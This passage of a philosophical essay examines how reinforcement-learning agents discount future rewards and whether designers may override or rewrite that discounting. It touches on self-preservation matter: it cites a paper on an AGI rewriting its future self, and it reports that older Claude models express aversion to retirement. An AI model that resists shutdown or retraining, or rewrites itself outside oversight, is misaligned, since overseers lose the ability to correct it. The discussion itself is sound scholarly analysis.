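This is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 1/(1/k + T), or k/(1 + kT). The agent still discounts hyperbolically, but with a lower k. If k starts at 0.02, it falls to 0.01 after 50 steps and to about 0.0067 after 100. The new weight of a reward that is t steps away is:

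1 / (1 + kt/(1 + kT)) = (1 + kT) · 1/(1 + k(T + t))

The fraction on the right is the weight the agent gave that reward at step 0. The factor in front, 1 + kT, is the same for every remaining reward, so the proportions between their weights do not change and the agent satisfies Lattimore and Hutter's condition. In the choice between 50 at step 100 and 100 at step 200, the agent values the rewards at 16.7 and 20 at the start, 33.3 and 40 at step 50, and 50 and 60 at step 100. It values the later reward more each time, so it keeps to its plan to wait.

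The result holds for any prior, not just the exponential one. Let S(t) be the chance, as seen from the start, that the agent reaches step t. Once it has reached step T, its chance of reaching a later step t is S(t)/S(T), and dividing by S(T) scales all the remaining weights equally. Any agent that discounts only by its up-to-date chance of survival therefore keeps to its plans, unless it learns something besides that it is still running.

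This gives designers another way to investigate why an agent discounts. If the agent reverses its choice without new evidence, its discounting probably doesn't reflect a belief about survival that it keeps up to date. It may be applying a fixed rule, or it may hold a belief that it fails to update. Designers need to check carefully for evidence the agent might have received. Dasgupta and Maskin's bird, for example, had good reason to give up on the blackberries, which had failed to ripen early. Designers also can't tell from consistent choices why an agent discounts, because an agent with a constant γ keeps to its plans whether γ represents a known hazard, a pure time preference or a setting that stabilises learning.

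### When the selves disagree

At step 0, the hyperbolic agent with a fixed k prefers the reward of 100, but at step 100 it prefers the reward of 50. Designers who want to respect its preferences have to decide whether to follow the earlier one or the later one.

Strotz argued that it is irrational to follow an old plan that is no longer the best by one's present preferences, so he did not think the earlier self has authority merely because it came first. He also saw nothing plainly irrational in a person who is in an "intertemporal tussle with himself", provided the person takes the conflict into account. But the later self doesn't have a better claim just because it is the one acting, since it is only one of many selves that the choice affects. If the agent discounts past rewards in the same way as future ones, only the selves from step 51 to step 116 favour the 50. The self at step 50 is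 undecided, and all the others favour the 100.

Temporal neutrality gives a better reason to side with the self at step 0. A hyperbolic agent far from both rewards is nearly neutral between their dates. At 1,000 steps before the reward of 50, it gives the later date 91 per cent of the weight of the earlier one, and this figure approaches 100 per cent as the distance grows. An exponential agent with γ = 0.99 gives the later date 36.6 per cent of the weight of the earlier one at any distance, so none of its earlier selves would agree with a neutral evaluator.

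An inconsistent agent's behavior depends on whether it foresees the conflict. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) distinguishes naive agents from sophisticated ones, which predict their own changes of mind. A naive agent plans to wait for the 100 but takes the 50. A sophisticated agent has the two options Strotz described. It can bind its later self or choose the best plan that it will actually carry out.

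At step 0, the hyperbolic agent would give up as much as 3.3 units to lock in the 100, because it values the 100 at 20 and the 50 it would otherwise end up with at 16.7. At step 100, it would give up as much as 16.7 units to undo the lock. Strotz opens his paper with a passage from the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus asks his crew to tie him up and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The crew can ignore his later pleas because he asked them to. Designers who hold a hyperbolic agent to its earlier plan have a similar justification only if the earlier self wanted to be held to it.

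If the agent cannot bind its later selves, it can treat them as other players in a game. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with three steps. The agent can take 4 units in the first step and nothing afterwards, or take 1 unit and leave the next choice to its second self. The second self can then take 3 units in the second step, or 1 unit in the second step and 3 in the third. The first self weights the three steps by 2, 1 and 2, so it values the immediate 4 units at 8, the route where the second self takes 3 units at 5, and the route that waits for the third step at 9. It prefers the last route, but the second self weights the second step by 3 and the third by 1, so it would take the 3 units and leave the first self with a value of 5. The first self should therefore take the 4 units immediately.

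Such games can have several solutions. The agent that looked two steps ahead and waited forever can avoid that outcome if its selves agree to collect at the first odd step, or at the first even one. The first agreement yields 1/2 immediately and the second yields 2/3 a step later, and no self has a reason to break either. Lattimore and Hutter see this ambiguity as another reason for designers to use time-consistent discounting from the start. But they also prove that an agent whose weights change only slightly from step to step loses little by changing its mind, so rounding errors are not a concern.

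More capable agents might repair the inconsistency themselves. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) criticises theorists of artificial general intelligence for assuming that a rational system would have time-consistent preferences. The standard exponential formula produces such preferences, but rationality does not require that formula. A system without them knows that its future self will disagree with it and may not carry out its plans, so it has a reason to restrict or rewrite that self. The paper adds that time dilation, the relativistic effect by which clocks can run at different rates, could complicate the repair.

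By its own present standards, an agent that rewrote itself in this way would do best to freeze its current weights, so that every later self uses the same proportions. The resulting discounting need not be neutral, or even exponential. The hyperbolic agent with k = 0.02 would give a reward at step t a weight of 1/(1 + 0.02t) for the rest of its life, however close step t comes. An uncertain agent reaches the same proportions by learning from its survival. The rewritten agent would grow more patient with age and keep its plans, as if it were updating a belief, even if it had never been in danger.

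## Does knowing more entitle designers to overrule the agent?

The Reducing Suffering essay argues in only two sentences, the first of them opening with "maybe", that people can rightly override an agent's discounting. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. The agent discounts future rewards only because it is uncertain whether it will still exist and whether its environment will stay the same.
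2. If it were certain of both, it would no longer want to discount.
3. The designers know that both conditions hold.
4. Therefore, the designers may override the agent's apparent preference for the earlier reward.

The first three statements describe the agent and what people know about it. The fourth is about what people may do, so it also needs a moral principle. Roughly, the principle would be that people may override a choice if whoever made it would have chosen differently knowing the facts. Tomasik does not state this principle, and it holds only in some cases. A host may knock a glass of poison out of a guest's hand. But neighbours who know something that would make a man leave his wife may not move him out of the house themselves.

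### Testing the steps

The first premise is false for many agents, since a designer may have chosen γ only to stabilise learning. It is also stronger than the argument needs. Suppose an agent estimates a 0.5 per cent chance of ending at each step, and also has a pure time preference that reduces a reward's weight by 0.5 per cent per step. Together these give a γ of about 0.99, so the agent takes a reward of 50 now over a reward of 100 after 100 steps. Once it is sure that it will survive, only the time preference remains, so it values the later reward at 60.6 and waits. But if the estimated risk is 0.3 per cent and the time preference 0.7 per cent, certainty raises the later reward's value only to 49.5, and the agent still takes the 50. Designers therefore have to know how much of the discounting comes from uncertainty.

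The second premise describes an agent that does not exist yet. If the real agent multiplies each reward by its estimated chance of surviving to collect it, the imagined agent differs only in that estimate, and designers can confidently predict what it would choose. A large trained network is harder to predict, because learning that it will run indefinitely might change its behaviour in many ways besides making it more patient.

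On the third premise, designers may know more than the agent about one thing and less about another. They have read the server contract, so they may know better how long the agent will run. But an agent that has traded in a market for a million steps may have better evidence of how often promised payments fail to arrive. In that case, the designers should correct its estimate of its own survival but not its estimate of how often payments fail. How sure they need to be depends on how much a mistake would harm the agent.

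If all three premises are true and informed preferences are what counts, the designers should evaluate the 100 as better for the agent by 50 units. They also have a good reason to inform the agent. But an agent that discounts only because it is uncertain will stop discounting once it learns the facts, so the designers won't need to overrule it. If no information could change its choice, the second premise is false. The argument therefore supports overruling the agent only when it would change its choice if informed but can't be informed before it has to choose.

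Rewriting has even less support, because an agent of this sort discounts future rewards only according to its estimate of its chance of surviving. Designers could set that estimate to 1 directly in its memory, which would be quicker than letting it learn from experience. This would inform the agent if it could still lower the estimate in response to new evidence, but locking the estimate would rewrite how it discounts.

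### The unsafe bridge

In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that others know to be unsafe, with no time to warn him. Mill thinks an officer, or anyone else, may seize the man and turn him back. He argues that this hardly infringes the man's liberty, because liberty is the freedom to act on one's own wishes and the man "does not desire to fall into the river".

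The officer serves a wish that the traveller already has. He needs to hold the man only briefly, because he can explain once they are off the bridge. By the same reasoning, designers could withhold the 50 just long enough to tell the agent that the 100 is safe, then offer it the 50 again. If the agent was discounting only out of uncertainty, it will now wait. If it takes the 50 anyway, it had another reason, and the designers have lost their justification for stopping it.

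Mill allows force only when the harm is certain. If the harm is merely possible, he thinks only the traveller can judge whether his reason for crossing justifies the risk, so others should warn him and let him go. He makes exceptions for children, delirious people, and anyone too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Designers have a weaker case than the officer does. The officer takes the traveller out of danger and delays him by only a few minutes. Designers who make an agent wait expose it to a risk, because it gives up a certain 50 units and gets nothing if the laptop crashes at step 60. The agent also has less to lose if nobody intervenes, since it would get 50 units instead of 100, while the traveller would probably die. The agent is more like a shareholder who is about to sell just before the price doubles. A friend who knows this should tell him, but few people would let the friend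 lock the shareholder's account.

Mill's rule of warning first, and using force only when there is no time to warn, also limits the damage if designers are wrong. When they inform an agent, it can weigh what they say against its own evidence. If they wrongly overrule one choice, the agent loses one reward. If they wrongly change its discounting, the mistake affects every later choice that involves a delay. Suppose they raise γ from 0.99 to 0.999 so that the agent will wait for one safe reward. The agent will then also value a reward of 100 that is 500 steps away at 60.6 instead of 0.7. It will turn down 50 now to wait for that reward, even though nobody has checked whether it is safe.

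After such a change, the agent would endorse waiting for the 100, which is 40.5 units better than taking the 50 by its new weights but was 13.4 units worse by its old ones. But this endorsement is poor evidence that the change was right, since any γ above about 0.9931 would have produced it. Similarly, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 answers questions about its own welfare as if someone had trained it how to answer them. He adds that he doesn't know what happened and thinks nobody else does. If he is right, the model's contentment is weak evidence that the training was good for it.

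The order has exceptions. If an agent gets the same offer every hundred steps for a million steps, designers who overrule it will have to do so ten thousand times. A small increase in γ might interfere less, especially if they keep a copy of the old parameters so they can undo the change.

### When information makes no difference

Warning an agent with a fixed discount factor γ is useless, because the agent would go on discounting future rewards no matter what it learned. That may seem a reason to overrule it, but since no missing fact explains its choice, designers who do so can't claim to be doing what it would want if it knew better. Mill's traveller is different because he would turn back from the unsafe bridge if he were warned in time.

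Designers can still evaluate the agent's welfare without discounting, and they can change the offer. An additional reward of 0.22 units for each step of waiting is worth about 13.9 units to the agent after discounting, just enough to make waiting better than taking the 50. The agent then chooses to wait and collects 122 units, including the extra 22, without designers blocking a choice or changing γ. They would have to be careful where they used this method, because an agent rewarded for waiting may also learn to idle.

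A more thorough solution is to replace γ with an estimate of survival that the agent revises as it gains experience. This is a form of rewriting, but it does not fix the agent's patience in advance. If the laptop started crashing, the agent would become cautious again, whereas an agent with a fixed γ of 0.9999 would not. The replacement makes good sense if γ was only the designer's guess about crashes, but if γ represented a pure time preference, it would abolish that preference.

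### Looking for a patient agent underneath

Economists disagree about a similar step in their own field. People's choices often depend on things that seem irrelevant, such as which dish a cafeteria puts at the front of the counter. Many behavioural economists treat such choices as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control, and judge the person's welfare by these "purified" preferences.

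Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this method treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists have studied the errors the shell causes, but they do not explain how the agent inside reasons or why its preferences should be coherent. In one experiment, students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between a mug and money valued the mug at $3.12. The gap seems irrational, but it does not show which valuation was mistaken.

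Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently. They then turn him into "SuperReasoner" by giving him Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and all published information, while changing nothing else about him. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but there may be no correct way to weigh health against enjoyment. If there isn't, he can follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error.

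An agent with a fixed γ of 0.99 can go through the same transformation. With a perfect model of its environment and unlimited computing power, it still calculates that the later reward is worth 36.6, and still takes the 50. Better reasoning makes its calculations more accurate but leaves γ unchanged. Designers can't uncover a more patient agent by deleting γ from the formula either. That has the same effect as setting γ to 1, which is as much a choice as 0.99.

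The objection does not apply to an agent that is wrong about its chance of surviving. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. For instance, energy companies sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to choose the cheapest, though it is reasonable to assume they would rather pay less. An agent that seeks as much reward as possible but overestimates its risk of ending is in the same position. Designers don't have to imagine an ideal version of it, because they can check its estimate of that risk.

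The philosopher Daniel Hausman has defended purification against the charge that it needs an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges, Hausman thinks others can infer that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that Joe's regrets also depend on the situation. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but if he finds in the cafeteria that he hasn't brought enough money for cake, he regrets having to eat the fruit. Treating the Joe at the mirror as the real one assumes that he has a hidden ability to weigh these things correctly, which they dispute.

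The hyperbolic agent that plans to wait for the 100 and then takes the 50 instead is much like Joe. Designers may have good reasons to side with its earlier self, such as temporal neutrality. But reasons for preferring one self to the other do not show that either is the real agent.

*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification without assuming a hidden reasoner. It relies on structural rationality, which requires only that a person's attitudes fit together, however the person arrived at them. Joe's purified preferences are those of an imagined Joe whose beliefs, intentions and preferences are coherent but otherwise as close as possible to the real Joe's. If he intends to stay healthy and believes this means choosing fruit, coherence requires him to intend to choose fruit.

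This defence may work for Joe, but it doesn't help designers who want to make a steadily impatient agent more patient. An agent with a γ of 0.99 already has consistent preferences and keeps to its plans, so the closest coherent version of it is the agent itself. A hyperbolic agent's changes of mind might count as incoherent, but designers could remove them in several ways. They could freeze its present discount weights or give it an exponential discount function, and it is unclear which would change the agent less.

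Designers may still believe that the agent would be better off with the 100, because they think an experience counts equally whenever it occurs. They would then be acting on their own view of what is good for the agent. Infante and colleagues give the example of a parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate. The parent may be right about what is good for the child, but the child really wants the chocolate and is not making a mistake. If designers are in the parent's position, they should justify themselves as guardians and not claim to be carrying out the agent's real wishes.

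### A preference the designers wrote

Unlike parents and economists, designers can answer that they created the preference themselves. A programmer typed the 0.95 in Tomasik's sidewalk program. If that number only records the programmer's decision, changing it to 0.99 seems to overrule only the programmer.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler start from a similar thought in their well-known argument for influencing people's choices. As Infante and colleagues report, they argued that cafeteria customers have no firm preferences before the director arranges the food. The director therefore can't just give them what they would have chosen anyway, and should arrange the food for their benefit. An agent's designers are in the same position before its first run, because they have to set the discount factor γ to something and no value is neutral.

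Once the agent is running, however, the origin of its preference matters less. People get their taste for sugar from evolution and learn what to admire from their parents, and we still regard the resulting wishes as theirs. Every preference has a cause, so if an agent's preferences matter morally at all, they can't stop mattering just because someone knows what caused them.

One could therefore hold that designers have more freedom to shape an agent's preferences before it exists than afterwards, because it does not yet have wishes they could go against. That freedom still has limits. Designers who set γ to 0 would create an agent that always gives up 1,000 units at the next step for one unit now. If its rewards matter morally, they have built something that makes its own life go badly, and its preference for this is a poor excuse.

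It is also hard to say when the agent starts to exist. A typical program begins with random settings and changes at every step of training. OpenAI lengthened the horizon of its Dota 2 system when the system was already a skilled player. Suppose one team decides before the first run that γ will rise from 0.9 to 0.99 over a million steps. A second team has no such plan but happens to make the same increases at the same steps. The two agents go through identical changes, yet a rule based on when the designers decided would permit the first team's changes and forbid the second's. It seems more sensible to ask whether a change would frustrate the wants of an agent that exists at the time. There is hardly any such agent in the first few steps of training, but there may well be one after years of use.

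Designers could avoid the problem by leaving the old agent as it is and starting a new one with a higher γ. But if they then stop the old agent to free its computer, they take away its future even though they never changed its preference.

### Securing the agent's future

Designers often decide how long an agent will run, so the third premise is then a statement of their own intentions, which they might change if their budget shrank. An agent that allows for a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step may be right to do so. Designers can remove its reason for caution by guaranteeing that it will keep running, instead of trying to change how it values late rewards.

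If designers make the agent wait for the 100 units, they should at least promise to keep it running until the reward arrives, or to give it at least 50 if they stop it earlier. Otherwise, if they overrule the agent and then stop it at step 60, they will have taken 50 units from it. The promise protects the agent from that loss if the designers change their plans, though a crash could still leave it with nothing.

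On 4 November 2025, Anthropic publicly committed to preserving the weights (the numerical parameters of a trained model) of all its publicly released models, and of any models it uses significantly inside the company from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised to interview each model when retiring it and to record any preferences the model expresses about the development and use of future models. Anthropic had already tried this with Claude Sonnet 3.6. The company reports, in a passage quoted in Kellogg's *Anthropic Model Depreciation Process* (2025), that the model was generally neutral about its retirement but asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Mowshowitz called these steps "beyond anything I've seen at other AI labs" in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*.

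Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026, the first of its models to go through the full retirement process. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*, the company usually shuts down old models entirely, because its costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of models it offers. It made an exception for Opus 3, which was especially popular, but has not promised to do the same for future models. It also does not promise to act on every preference a model expresses.

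A model can be preserved without being run. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that requests to a retired model fail. The company says it hopes to make past models publicly available again at some point, but gives no date. A stored agent collects no rewards, so for the purposes of discounting, it has survived only if somebody starts it again.

Suppose an agent with no pure time preference can take a reward of 50 now or wait for 100 at step 100, and has a 1 per cent chance of being retired at each step. Its chance of reaching step 100 without interruption is 36.6 per cent, so it should take the 50 if retirement is permanent. It should wait if a retired agent has more than about a 21 per cent chance of being restarted and then collecting the 100. A promise to store the weights makes a restart possible, but designers would have to promise to run the model again to make one likely.

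Some critics think that developers are already changing their models' attitudes to the future when they should be changing what will happen to the models. Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, reports that older Claude models express strong aversion to being retired, and that newer ones express much less. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with Anthropic in ways that damage them. The essay is unfinished, and Anima Labs, the research group it was written for, did not review the published version. Its evidence is also hard to interpret, because a model might give the same calm answers if it had learned to talk about retirement differently, whether or not it has any attitude to retirement.

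### Who benefits from patience

Owners often gain from an agent that pursues distant goals without stopping for small rewards, as OpenAI did with its Dota 2 system. This gives them a motive to be too easily persuaded that the agent's discounting should be corrected. They are also the main source of information about why the agent discounts and how long it will run.

Governments that influence people's choices face a similar conflict. Infante and colleagues point out that many "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented, are not meant to benefit the people they influence. The British government's Behavioural Insights Team, for example, has designed nudges that make people more likely to pay their taxes on time. Such policies can be legitimate, but their defenders have to justify them by the public good. Likewise, an owner who wants a more productive agent should not present the change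 as a favour to the agent.

Reversing the case is one way to test an owner's motives. An agent with a γ of 0.999 values the later reward at 90.5 and waits for it, but its designers know they will stop it at step 60, so it will get nothing. Since they again know something the agent does not, the same argument implies that they should persuade it to take the 50. If an owner corrects agents that are too cautious but keeps quiet when they are too patient, the corrections are not for the agents' sake.

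Software that makes people less short-sighted raises the same questions, but people can consent to it. *When and Why Hyperbolic Discounting Matters for Reinforcement Learning Interventions* (Moore, Nofshin and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that encourage users to pursue a long-term goal, such as an app that reminds someone that physical therapy will allow them to return to a favourite sport. In its model, the person can reach the goal or settle for a closer distraction such as television, and every step of effort carries a small penalty. Although the app only reminds the person of a reason to continue, the model represents the reminder as lowering their hyperbolic discount rate, k, for one step.

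Moore and colleagues treat a missed reminder as worse than an unnecessary one, because a missed reminder may keep the user from reaching their goal, while an unnecessary one is only annoying. They therefore let the program underestimate the user's patience. In one standard approximation, the program models someone with a k of 0.05 as an exponential discounter with a γ of about 0.951. The person gives a reward 20 steps away half its full weight, but the model gives it only 37 per cent. Moore and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this approximation never misses a necessary reminder, and they derive another that also avoids misses but sends fewer unnecessary reminders. They tested their methods only on simulated people.

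A few unnecessary reminders are acceptable for someone who installed an app to keep up their exercises, because they chose the goal and can ignore or delete the app. Intervening too often is harder to defend when nobody asked for the help. Designers who would rather correct ten agents needlessly than miss one that needs correcting will also correct agents that had good reason to be cautious.

Most learning programs cannot ask for help with their discounting, and an agent with a fixed γ of 0.99 would have no reason to. The hyperbolic agent is most like the person who installs the app, because it would give up some reward in advance to be held to its plan. If designers offered to hold it to its plan and it accepted, they could later make it wait with its prior agreement.

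## How much discounting should remain under uncertainty?

If an agent discounts future rewards only because it might not survive, some discounting is justified, since no program runs forever. Designers who know that the agent exaggerates this risk should therefore replace its discount factor γ with s, their best estimate of its probability of surviving each step, rather than raise γ to 1. A reward k steps away then counts for sᵏ of its full value.

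### Where the agent and its designers disagree

An agent can take a near reward r or wait k steps for a later reward R. It values the later reward at γᵏR, so it takes the near one if r/R is greater than γᵏ. A temporally neutral evaluator values the later reward at sᵏR and prefers the near one only if r/R is greater than sᵏ. When s is higher than γ, they disagree if:

γᵏ < r/R < sᵏ

In the running example, the agent has a γ of 0.99 and the later reward is 100 units after 100 steps. If the designers put the chance of failure at 0.01 per cent per step, s is 0.9999. The later reward is then worth 99.0 units to the designers and 36.6 to the agent. If the near reward is between those two values, as the 50 units in the example are, the designers would wait and the agent would not. Outside that range, they would make the same choice.

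The designers do not need certainty to recommend waiting. Waiting is better than taking the 50 if the agent has a more than even chance of reaching step 100, which means a failure risk below about 0.69 per cent per step. Their recommendation would therefore be right even if the true risk were up to about 69 times their estimate. If the near reward were 98 instead of 50, the recommendation would be wrong if the risk were just over twice their estimate.

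The range of disagreement also depends on the delay. It is widest at about 460 steps, where it runs from 1 to 95 units. At 100,000 steps it almost disappears, because neither the agent nor the designers expect the agent to last that long.

Sometimes a false belief about survival makes no difference. In *Discounting Strategies for Planning in Hazardous Environments*, Salvador (2024) tested agents in a version of Pathworld with seven paths. When there was no danger, the longest path was best, and agents took it as long as their γ was above about 0.988. This threshold follows from the inequality. The longest path gives 7 units of reward instead of 6 but takes 13 more steps, so an agent prefers it if γ¹³ is greater than 6/7. An agent with γ = 0.99 therefore did as well as one that knew it was safe.

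### What counts as surviving

A laptop crash is only one of the events that could come between an agent and its reward.

| Event | What happens to the later reward | How to count the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Crash, then a restart from a saved copy | It arrives late | As a delay, which does not matter in itself |
| Crash without a saved copy, or permanent shutdown | The agent loses it | As a failure to survive |
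| Retraining | An altered agent may collect it | As a failure only if the altered agent is a different one |
| Replacement | Another agent may collect it | As a failure for the old agent, though its owner may lose nothing |
| A new task | The agent gets some other reward | By how much the other reward is worth on average |

Retraining is the hardest of these to judge, because people disagree about how much an agent can change and still be the same agent. But designers don't always have to settle the question. Suppose each step carries a 0.01 per cent chance of a crash and a 0.5 per cent chance of retraining. The later reward is worth 60.0 if retraining ends the agent and 99.0 if it does not. Both values are above 50, so the agent should turn down the near reward of 50 in either case. Designers would need an answer only if the near reward were between 60.0 and 99.0.

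With language models, it is also unclear what has to survive. A company can run thousands of copies of one model at once, each in its own conversation. A copy may end when its user closes the conversation, while the model's parameters last for years.

If ten copies each have an independent 1 per cent chance of ending at each step, any one copy has a 36.6 per cent chance of reaching step 100, but the chance that at least one will is 99.0 per cent. If the 100 units stand for a job that any copy could finish, the company should value them at 99.0. If they stand for an experience of the copy that waits, they are worth 36.6 to that copy. Someone who agrees with Parfit that psychological connections are what matters in survival might count part of what one copy receives as a benefit to another, at least until their conversations have made them different. If all ten copies run on one server that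 has a 1 per cent chance of failing at each step, they end together, and the chance that any of them finishes the job is only 36.6 per cent.

### A believable risk

If a discount rate stands for a risk, designers can ask whether the risk is believable. The economist Nicholas Stern did this in the *Stern Review*, his 2006 report on the economics of climate change. He argued that the only sound ethical reason to give future generations' wellbeing less weight is that they might not exist. The review discounts by 0.1 per cent a year for this risk, which implies that humanity has a 90.5 per cent chance of surviving the next century. Stern thought even this risk seemed high, because humanity would have been remarkably lucky to survive this long at that level of risk. A rate of 1.5 per cent would imply a 78 per cent chance of extinction within a century, which he found implausible.

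Most values of γ would fail the same test. If an agent takes one step per second, a γ of 0.99 implies a 63 per cent chance of failing within 100 seconds. Even an s of 0.9999 gives it an average life of less than three hours. For a laptop that crashes once a month on average, s is about 0.9999996. But 0.99 could be reasonable for a commercial product that takes one step per month and that its company might cancel.

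Greaves explains in *Discounting for climate change* that Stern discounted goods by 1.4 per cent a year. Of this, 0.1 percentage points allowed for the risk of extinction, and the rest reflected his expectation that people would grow richer and extra goods would matter less to them. Many other economists who studied climate change used 4 to 6 per cent. If an agent's rewards stand for experiences, growing wealth is no reason to discount them, so only the allowance for extinction carries over.

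That allowance covers only risks unrelated to the choice, such as a meteorite strike. If waiting endangers a robot, its designers should likewise subtract the danger from the value of waiting and leave the robot's other choices alone.

The risk need not be constant either. *The discount rate is not zero* reports that the philosopher Toby Ord would also discount only for the risk of catastrophe, and that he expects this risk to change over time. An agent might be most likely to fail just after a software update. If its failure risk is 1 per cent per step for the first 20 steps and 0.01 per cent per step for the next 80, the later reward is worth 81.1.

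### Counting each risk once

Designers who estimate the risk of failure correctly can still set γ too low if the agent's forecasts already include that risk. Suppose the risk is 1 per cent per step and a reward of 100 is 100 steps away. The forecasts alone reduce the reward's expected value to 36.6, and a γ of 0.99 reduces it again to 13.4. The agent would then take a near reward between 13.4 and 36.6 when its designers would prefer it to wait, even though they agree about the risk. In this case the designers should raise γ to 1. The agent will still be cautious because its forecasts include the danger.

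A designer can also discount too little when an agent trains in a simulator that never fails and is then deployed in a robot that can. Fedus and colleagues see discounting as a way to prepare agents for risks they did not meet in training. If the robot has a 0.01 per cent chance of failing at each step, the agent should train with a γ of 0.9999.

An agent can need both allowances. If shutdowns ended its training runs at a rate of 0.5 per cent, and crashes will add another 0.5 per cent after training, a γ of 0.995 gives the later reward the correct weight of 0.367.

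### Doubts about the estimate

Designers may be unsure of s themselves. Suppose they are 95 per cent confident that the failure risk is 0.01 per cent per step, but see a 5 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes it 5 per cent. The agent's chance of reaching step 100 is then:

0.95 × 0.9999¹⁰⁰ + 0.05 × 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.941

The later reward is worth 94.1, about five units less than without the doubt, and the agent should still wait. The designers would make a mistake if they averaged the two risks first. The table shows the result of applying that average, about 0.26 per cent per step, at every delay.

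| Delay in steps | Correct value of a reward of 100 | Constant risk that gives the same value | Value using the average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.7 | 0.26% | 99.7 |
| 100 | 94.1 | 0.061% | 77.1 |
| 1,000 | 86.0 | 0.015% | 7.4 |
| 10,000 | 34.9 | 0.0105% | Almost 0 |

The third column falls towards 0.01 per cent, the lower of the two possible risks. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) proved a similar result for interest rates. Nobody knows what return investments will earn in a hundred years, so he considered several possible rates and averaged the discount factors they imply. At long delays, the scenarios with high rates contribute almost nothing to the average, so it shrinks at close to the lowest rate.

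Designers still can't simply assume the lowest risk. Weitzman's result describes how fast a reward's weight shrinks at long delays, but the weight also depends on how probable the low risk is. If the designers were 95 per cent confident that the laptop had the fault, the reward of 100 after 100 steps would be worth only 5.5, and the agent should take the 50.

The result also requires the uncertainty to be about something that stays fixed, such as whether a laptop has the hidden fault. If each step instead had an independent 5 per cent chance of being dangerous, averaging the two risks would be correct and the later reward would be worth 77.1.

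Economists have argued about Weitzman's method because an equally natural calculation gives the opposite answer. Suppose the interest rate for the next 200 years is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. Weitzman's method averages the present values under the two rates, which makes £1 million in 200 years worth about £68,000 today. Christian Gollier pointed out that one could instead average what money invested today would grow to. The £1 million is then worth only about £116, and the effective rate rises with time towards the highest possible one. *How Should the Distant Future Be Discounted when Discount Rates are Uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman 2009) shows that the two methods agree if people plan their spending optimally and the calculation allows for how much an extra pound matters in each scenario. The effective rate then falls with time towards the lowest possible one. Greaves reports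 a broad consensus that something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though economists still disagree about why and under what conditions.

The dispute has little bearing on survival, because an agent cannot invest its chance of survival to earn a return. Gollier's method would value the agent's later reward of 100 units at 10.6, yet about 941 of every 1,000 agents in its position would collect the full reward.

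Averaging over moral views is more controversial. Designers might be unsure whether to respect γ as a pure time preference, which makes the later reward worth 36.6, or to discount only for failure, which makes it worth 99.0. If they found both views equally plausible, they could average the two values to get 67.8 and recommend waiting. But according to Greaves, some philosophers think doubts about ethics should not affect what we do, and others think we should act on whichever view is most likely to be right.

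Designers should let the agent update any initial estimate as it survives, because fixed non-exponential weights could make the agent reverse its plans. After 100 steps without a failure, the probability of the hidden fault drops from 5 per cent to about 0.03 per cent.

### If the laptop crashes

In the Reducing Suffering essay, Tomasik remarks that if the laptop crashed, the agent "would have been right" to prefer the earlier reward. That is true only in the sense that its choice would have turned out well. If the laptop crashes at step 60, an agent that took the 50 has 50 units more than if it had waited. But if the failure risk was 0.01 per cent per step, about 990 of every 1,000 agents that waited would have collected the 100, so waiting was the better choice given that risk, even if the laptop happened to crash.

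Whether a choice was right on the evidence depends on whose evidence we use. An agent may have good reason to put a risk at 1 per cent while its designers have good reason to put it at 0.01 per cent. Whether or not a crash occurs, the designers can then say that the agent chose sensibly given what it knew, but that waiting would have been better given what they knew.

But if the designers thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the laptop had a hidden fault, a crash within 100 steps should raise their estimate to 84 per cent, because a faulty laptop almost always fails in that time and a sound one rarely does. The later reward is then worth only about 16 units to the next agent on the same laptop, so that agent should take the 50.

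Tomasik's remark works better as a reason to keep some discounting. Because a crash is possible, an agent with an s of 0.9999 should take any near reward above 99.0, even if no crash ever happens.

### Correcting too much or too little

In the running example, the agent loses the same amount from either mistake. If it takes the 50 when it would have survived to collect the 100, it misses out on 50 units, and if it waits and fails to survive, it also loses 50. If the near reward were 90, the agent would lose 90 units by waiting in vain and only 10 by taking the near reward needlessly. The designers' rule already allows for this difference, since under it the agent would wait for the 100 only if its chance of survival were above 90 per cent.

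A wrong discount factor affects many choices, so designers also need to know the average loss per choice. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between 100 units later and a near reward that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 units. Let w be the agent's true chance of surviving the delay and v the weight it gives the later reward. It chooses wrongly only when the near reward lies between 100w and 100v, and its average loss per choice is 50(w − v)². The table applies this formula to an agent with a true survival probability of 0.9999 per step.

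| Delay in steps | Average loss with γ = 0.99 | Average loss with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 19.5 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 40.9 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.8 | 20.0 |

When delays are short, an agent that treats survival as certain loses almost no reward, while one that keeps γ at 0.99 loses a lot because it exaggerates the danger. Beyond about 6,900 steps, the agent's chance of survival drops below one half, and treating survival as certain becomes the worse choice. A designer who tests a new γ only on short delays could miss this reversal.

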